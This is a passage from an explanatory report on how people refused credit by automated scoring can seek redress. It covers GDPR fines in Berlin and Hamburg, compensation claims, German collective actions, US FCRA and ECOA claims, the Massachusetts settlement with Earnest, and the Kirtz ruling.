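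An ombudsman is suited to complaints about a single mistake that letters and bank statements can prove. SCHUFA has an ombudsman for people who have already complained to the company without success. Germany's private banks share an ombudsman whose decisions bind the bank in disputes worth up to 10,000 euros. In Britain, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service binds the lender if the consumer accepts it. Ombudsmen rarely order a lender to grant a loan, though, because they generally leave lending policy to the lender.

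A data protection authority is the better choice when a company refuses to explain a score or correct an entry, because it can demand documents that the applicant cannot get. Under the GDPR, the authority must tell the complainant about the progress or outcome within three months, or the complainant can go to court. National courts must also be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full, as The Paypers' *The CJEU issues a landmark EU data protection ruling* reports. But complainants cannot insist on a penalty, because the CJEU held in 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or other measure if none is necessary to remedy the breach.

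Financial regulators mostly look for patterns in complaints. Germany's BaFin, for example, uses complaints to supervise banks but does not settle private disputes. A complaint to a regulator is therefore most useful when combined with another way of seeking redress. In the EU, a person may complain to the data protection authority and sue at the same time.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

In Berlin, a bank's software rejected a man's credit card application using the personal details, income and occupation he had entered, along with information from outside sources. The man had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, so he asked why. The bank described its scoring method in general terms but refused to tell him why it considered him a poor risk.

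He complained to Berlin's data protection commissioner, who fined the bank 300,000 euros, according to the commissioner's annual report (BlnBDI, *Jahresbericht 2023*). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023. The commissioner held that the bank should have told him which data it relied on, which factors were decisive and how the criteria applied to his case. Without this information, he could not meaningfully contest the refusal.

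In setting the fine, the commissioner considered the bank's high turnover and its deliberate choice to design its application and information process this way. She reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the breach and begun to change the process. The bank accepted the fine.

Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, 492,000 euros, on a financial company in 2025. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the company had not adequately answered their requests for reasons. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). This company, too, accepted its fine.

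Each fine accounted for more than half of the total its authority had imposed that year, counted to the end of September in Hamburg's case. Both authorities evidently took unexplained refusals seriously. But they imposed the fines for the missing explanations, and their accounts do not cover whether the software predicted default accurately. Neither authority reports that any customer received a card or compensation as a result.

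Few complaints lead to a penalty. In 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner received complaints or requests for advice in 5,537 cases and issued 139 reprimands and two orders, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). These figures do not give a success rate for complaints, because many of those people only wanted advice.

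Authorities can also act without an individual complaint. In October 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority inspected large debt collection companies and fined one of them 900,000 euros for failing to delete data on time (EDPB, *Hamburg SA conducts sector-wide investigation on credit collection services*, 2024). Such inspections can find outdated debt records that the people concerned don't know about.

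An order to change a scoring practice may help applicants more than a fine. In September 2025 the Austrian authority ruled that the credit bureau KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring, which had led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The authority restricted the bureau's processing and ordered both companies to disclose information, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The campaign group noyb had filed the complaint almost 13 months earlier. A company may still challenge such an order, or nobody may enforce it, as in the case of CK and her phone contract.

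A company that fights a fine can delay the outcome for years. In 2019 the Berlin authority fined the housing company Deutsche Wohnen about 14.5 million euros over its storage of personal data. The case went to the CJEU and back, and a Berlin court confirmed only in June 2026 that the company had broken the law, according to BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026). By accepting their fines, the two financial companies therefore saved the authorities a great deal of time.

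### Compensation under European law

Fines go to the state, so people who want compensation must claim it from the company under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers both financial loss and harm such as distress or a damaged reputation. In 2023 the CJEU held that the claimant must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused actual damage, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

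Compensation for distress or a damaged reputation can be small. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice left in place an award of 500 euros to a customer whose phone company had wrongly reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA. The customer had sought at least 6,000 euros. The court held that such compensation is only meant to make up for the damage, so judges may not increase it to deter the company.

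Financial losses can be larger but are harder to prove. Suppose the applicant, after being refused at 580 points, borrows 10,000 euros elsewhere at 9% interest instead of 6% and repays the whole loan after one year. The false entry has then cost the applicant 300 euros. To recover this sum, the applicant has to show that the original lender would have approved the loan with the correct score of 620. An explanation of the refusal can provide that evidence if it states that 600 points would have been enough. Without it, the applicant may be unable to prove that the false entry caused the loss.

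The loser of a German lawsuit normally pays the winner's legal costs. Few people would take that risk for 300 euros without legal insurance, however strong their case.

### What consumer associations can do in Germany

The German act of May 2026, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, also lets consumer associations seek injunctions over breaches of sections 30 and 37a. An injunction is a court order for a company to stop an unlawful practice. An association such as vzbv can seek one in its own name, without needing a refused applicant to sue.

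This is particularly useful when the fault lies in a standard procedure. If a bank's refusal letters never mention the right to a review by a person, the letters are the evidence. An association could also challenge a score that uses address data, since section 37a bans that input whether or not it changed anyone's result. The association would not have to prove that any applicant lost money.

An injunction changes only what the company does in future, so it does not reverse an earlier refusal or compensate anyone. If the company breaks the order, it can face a further penalty, which again goes to the state.

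Since October 2023, German law has offered a separate collective action for claiming money. An association can sue a company on behalf of at least 50 consumers with similar claims, who join by adding their names to a public register free of charge. The similarity requirement is easier to meet when a bureau charged everyone the same unlawful fee than when it produced wrong scores, because one person may have lost a mortgage and another nothing. Even then, the court could decide the shared question of whether the bureau broke the law.

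### What Americans can claim

An American who sues over a false entry in a credit report relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Consumers can generally sue a furnisher, the company that supplied the entry, for a poor investigation only if they first disputed the entry through a credit bureau. Someone who complained only to the bank may have no claim against it, even if the bank handled the complaint carelessly.

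If a company broke the Act through negligence, the consumer can recover actual losses. If it did so wilfully, the consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court can add punitive damages. A successful claimant also recovers reasonable legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim.

Some people with errors in their credit files cannot claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had placed alerts on the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed a claim over these alerts for the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other companies during the period at issue, but not for the other 6,332. A person whose incorrect score was never sent to a lender would face the same obstacle.

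Credit discrimination falls under ECOA, which has different limits. Applicants can recover actual losses, legal fees and up to $10,000 each in punitive damages. In a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of a large group, total punitive damages may not exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender worth $30 million would therefore pay at most $300,000 in punitive damages, or $15 each for 20,000 refused applicants, though they could also recover their actual losses. Applicants normally have five years to sue.

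Applicants can claim damages for the same violation under ECOA or state law, but not both. State law may be the better choice where it offers higher damages or a clearer disparate impact rule.

### The Massachusetts case against Earnest

On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. But the settlement document, the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes them in unusual detail because state investigators had seen the company's policies and internal messages.

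Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on their loans. If two graduates had the same income, debts and payment record, the one from a college where 12% of borrowers default would get a lower score than the one from a college where 4% do. According to the attorney general, this made black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused a loan or given worse terms. The document does not give the size of the gap.

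Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders), without first assessing whether they could repay.

Staff decisions caused further problems, according to the attorney general. Until 2018, employees could override the model without a written policy on when to do so, and could offer better terms to someone with a job at a leading law firm. Earnest then designed a model for new student loans partly or wholly to reproduce earlier decisions on refinancing. A model built that way can repeat patterns in those decisions even if the patterns had little to do with repayment. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

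Applicants might learn none of this from their refusal letters. Employees chose the reasons from a menu that at times lacked some of the education facts the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. At other times, software failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its result.

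Earnest agreed to pay 2.5 million dollars to the state. The attorney general may choose to pass some or all of it on to consumers. Earnest must also stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings, and may no longer reject people automatically for lacking a green card.

The company must test its lending models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year and after certain events, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later defaults. With those records, the attorney general could compare predicted and actual default rates for Massachusetts borrowers, although she would still need to know or estimate their race.

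The agreement is weaker on what happens after a test. It sets no adverse impact ratio that a model must meet and no amount of accuracy that Earnest must be willing to give up for a fairer model. Earnest can run the tests itself, and the agreement does not require it to publish the results. It had up to about 11 months to review its compliance, correct any faults and report to the attorney general, and must then report annually for three more years.

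### What a state can do alone

The Massachusetts attorney general investigated under the state's consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and did not need a federal regulator to do so. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as the latest example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks.

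ECOA lets the CFPB decide that a state's credit discrimination law conflicts with the Act, unless the state law gives applicants greater protection. The CFPB therefore cannot use this power to make states follow its retreat from disparate impact. A company can still ask a court to strike down a state rule, as mortgage lenders have done in New Jersey.

The Earnest case also has a weakness, because several of the attorney general's allegations treated a breach of ECOA as a breach of state law. This matters more since the CFPB removed disparate impact from its regulation in July 2026, as a lender could dispute that link while the lawsuits against the new rule continue. An attorney general bringing a similar case now would do better to argue that the practice is unfair under state law, whatever ECOA requires. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement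 With Student Loan Lender* (2025) notes that the office warned companies in April 2024 that existing state laws apply to algorithmic decisions.

The ban on the two college variables covers all of Earnest's current and future models, so the state settlement should also help applicants in other states. But if a state's attorney general takes no interest in credit scoring, its residents depend on another state to investigate their lender.

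The settlement does not stop refused applicants from suing Earnest themselves, but some may be too late. ECOA's normal five-year limit for refusals based on the cohort default rate had run out by September 2022, almost three years before the public learned of the case. An applicant Earnest rejected over immigration status in June 2023 has until June 2028 to sue, although that claim may depend on the disputed disparate impact test.

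### Why one refusal cannot prove a gap

Refused applicants know their own credit file and the result, but to prove disparate impact they need to know how the lender treated other applicants. If a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women, a woman who asks ten male and ten female friends about their applications would expect to hear of seven approvals among the men and six among the women. But even if the lender approved 65% of each sex, she would hear of more approvals among the men in about 41% of such comparisons.

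With records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same gap of 10 percentage points is nearly five standard errors, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An expert could then use credit histories to test whether differences in risk explain the gap. The applicant lacks these records, which the lender holds.

An American lawsuit can force a lender to hand over past applications, internal tests and the model itself during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Nothing in ECOA prevents claimants from obtaining a lender's credit standards this way. But claimants first have to present enough facts to persuade the judge that discrimination is plausible. Public data on race and approvals can help them do so for mortgages. No comparable data exist for credit cards, so claimants may need other evidence of discrimination before they can demand the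 lender's records.

Class actions spread the cost of statistical experts over many applicants. Applicants scored by the same model also share a common question, since the lender applied one formula to all of them. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a class action by about 1.5 million female Walmart employees, largely because local managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion. Applicants whom Earnest's employees judged individually could face the same problem, while those who lost points through its scorecard would have a stronger case for suing together.

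During discovery, judges often let only lawyers and experts see a lender's formula, and a settlement can end the case before any of it becomes public. Many American credit contracts also require private arbitration and forbid class actions. Someone who never became a customer may not have agreed to such a clause, although application terms can contain one.

European courts generally order much less disclosure, but equality law can shift the burden of proof. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the European Court of Justice held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove the system was fair if women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees. Applicants could argue by analogy that a lender with a secret formula should have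 to prove the formula is fair, but they would still need figures showing a difference in average outcomes between groups.

In 2012 the same court decided that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what basis. But an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence against it. A refused borrower therefore has reason to ask for comparative figures in writing, even if the lender is unlikely to provide them.

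Proving direct discrimination takes less data than proving indirect discrimination. A man whom Svea Ekonomi refused credit in Finland did not have to compare men's and women's approval rates, because the lender's scoring rules gave men fewer points than women.

### Challenging a public lender

A person who disputes a decision by a public body can often ask a court for judicial review. The court examines whether the body followed the law and a fair procedure, but it does not usually decide whether the person deserves a loan. For example, if a state lender used an input that its own regulations forbid, the court could cancel the refusal and send the application back to the lender, which might then refuse it again for a lawful reason.

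Judicial review depends on who made the decision. An FHA applicant normally receives the refusal from a private lender, so there may be no decision by HUD for a court to review, even if TOTAL returned "refer". Federal courts also cannot award money in an ordinary Administrative Procedure Act review of an agency's decision.

A public ombudsman is cheaper than a lawsuit and can look at poor service that breaks no law, such as months of unanswered letters. If a phone company records a Hustler Fund repayment too late and the borrower's rating falls, the borrower could complain to Kenya's national ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice, which can ask the Fund to trace the payment. The borrower could also complain to the country's data protection commissioner, who must by law deal with complaints within 90 days and can order compensation. A court can set aside an unfair administrative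 decision, but it normally expects people to try the available complaint procedures first.

### The Kirtz ruling

Reginald Kirtz had loans from the Rural Housing Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture. According to Wheeler (2024), in *US Can Be Sued for Unfixed Credit Report Errors, Justices Say*, the department falsely reported to TransUnion that the loans were past due and did not correct the error after Kirtz disputed it. When he sued, the department invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that people cannot sue the government without its consent. Federal appeals courts disagreed on whether Congress had consented to lawsuits over credit reporting.

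The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Kirtz on 8 February 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz*. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows claims against "any person" who breaks the relevant duties, and defines a person to include a government agency. The Court found this clear enough to remove the government's immunity. It had to decide only whether Kirtz's lawsuit could proceed, not whether the report about him was false.

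NCLC's *Supreme Court* points out that the Kirtz ruling applies to every federal agency that reports debts to the bureaus, including the Department of Education for student loans. It should also cover agencies that obtain credit reports without a permitted reason. But it does not make an agency liable for every bad score. Someone with a false student loan entry could sue the Department of Education for failing to investigate a dispute, but the ruling gives no help to a person who only disagrees with TOTAL's formula.

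The ruling does not remove the immunity of American states. The Constitution bars people from suing a state agency for damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in federal court unless the state consents. States are generally immune in their own courts too. A city or local loan agency may be easier to sue, because it must prove that it is an arm of the state to claim the same immunity.

NCLC expects the reasoning in Kirtz to extend to ECOA, which also defines a person to include government agencies. But ECOA expressly exempts governments from punitive damages. If a federal lender discriminated against an applicant and caused a loss of $3,000, the applicant could claim the $3,000 and legal fees, but not the $10,000 in punitive damages that a court could add against a private bank. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no such general exemption, but American courts traditionally presume that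 governments do not owe punitive damages, so a claimant may not be able to recover them under that Act either.

In Germany, data protection authorities generally cannot fine public bodies, so a state lender that refused to explain a score would not face a penalty like the Berlin bank's. The applicant could still claim compensation from the lender under the GDPR, on the same terms as from a private company.
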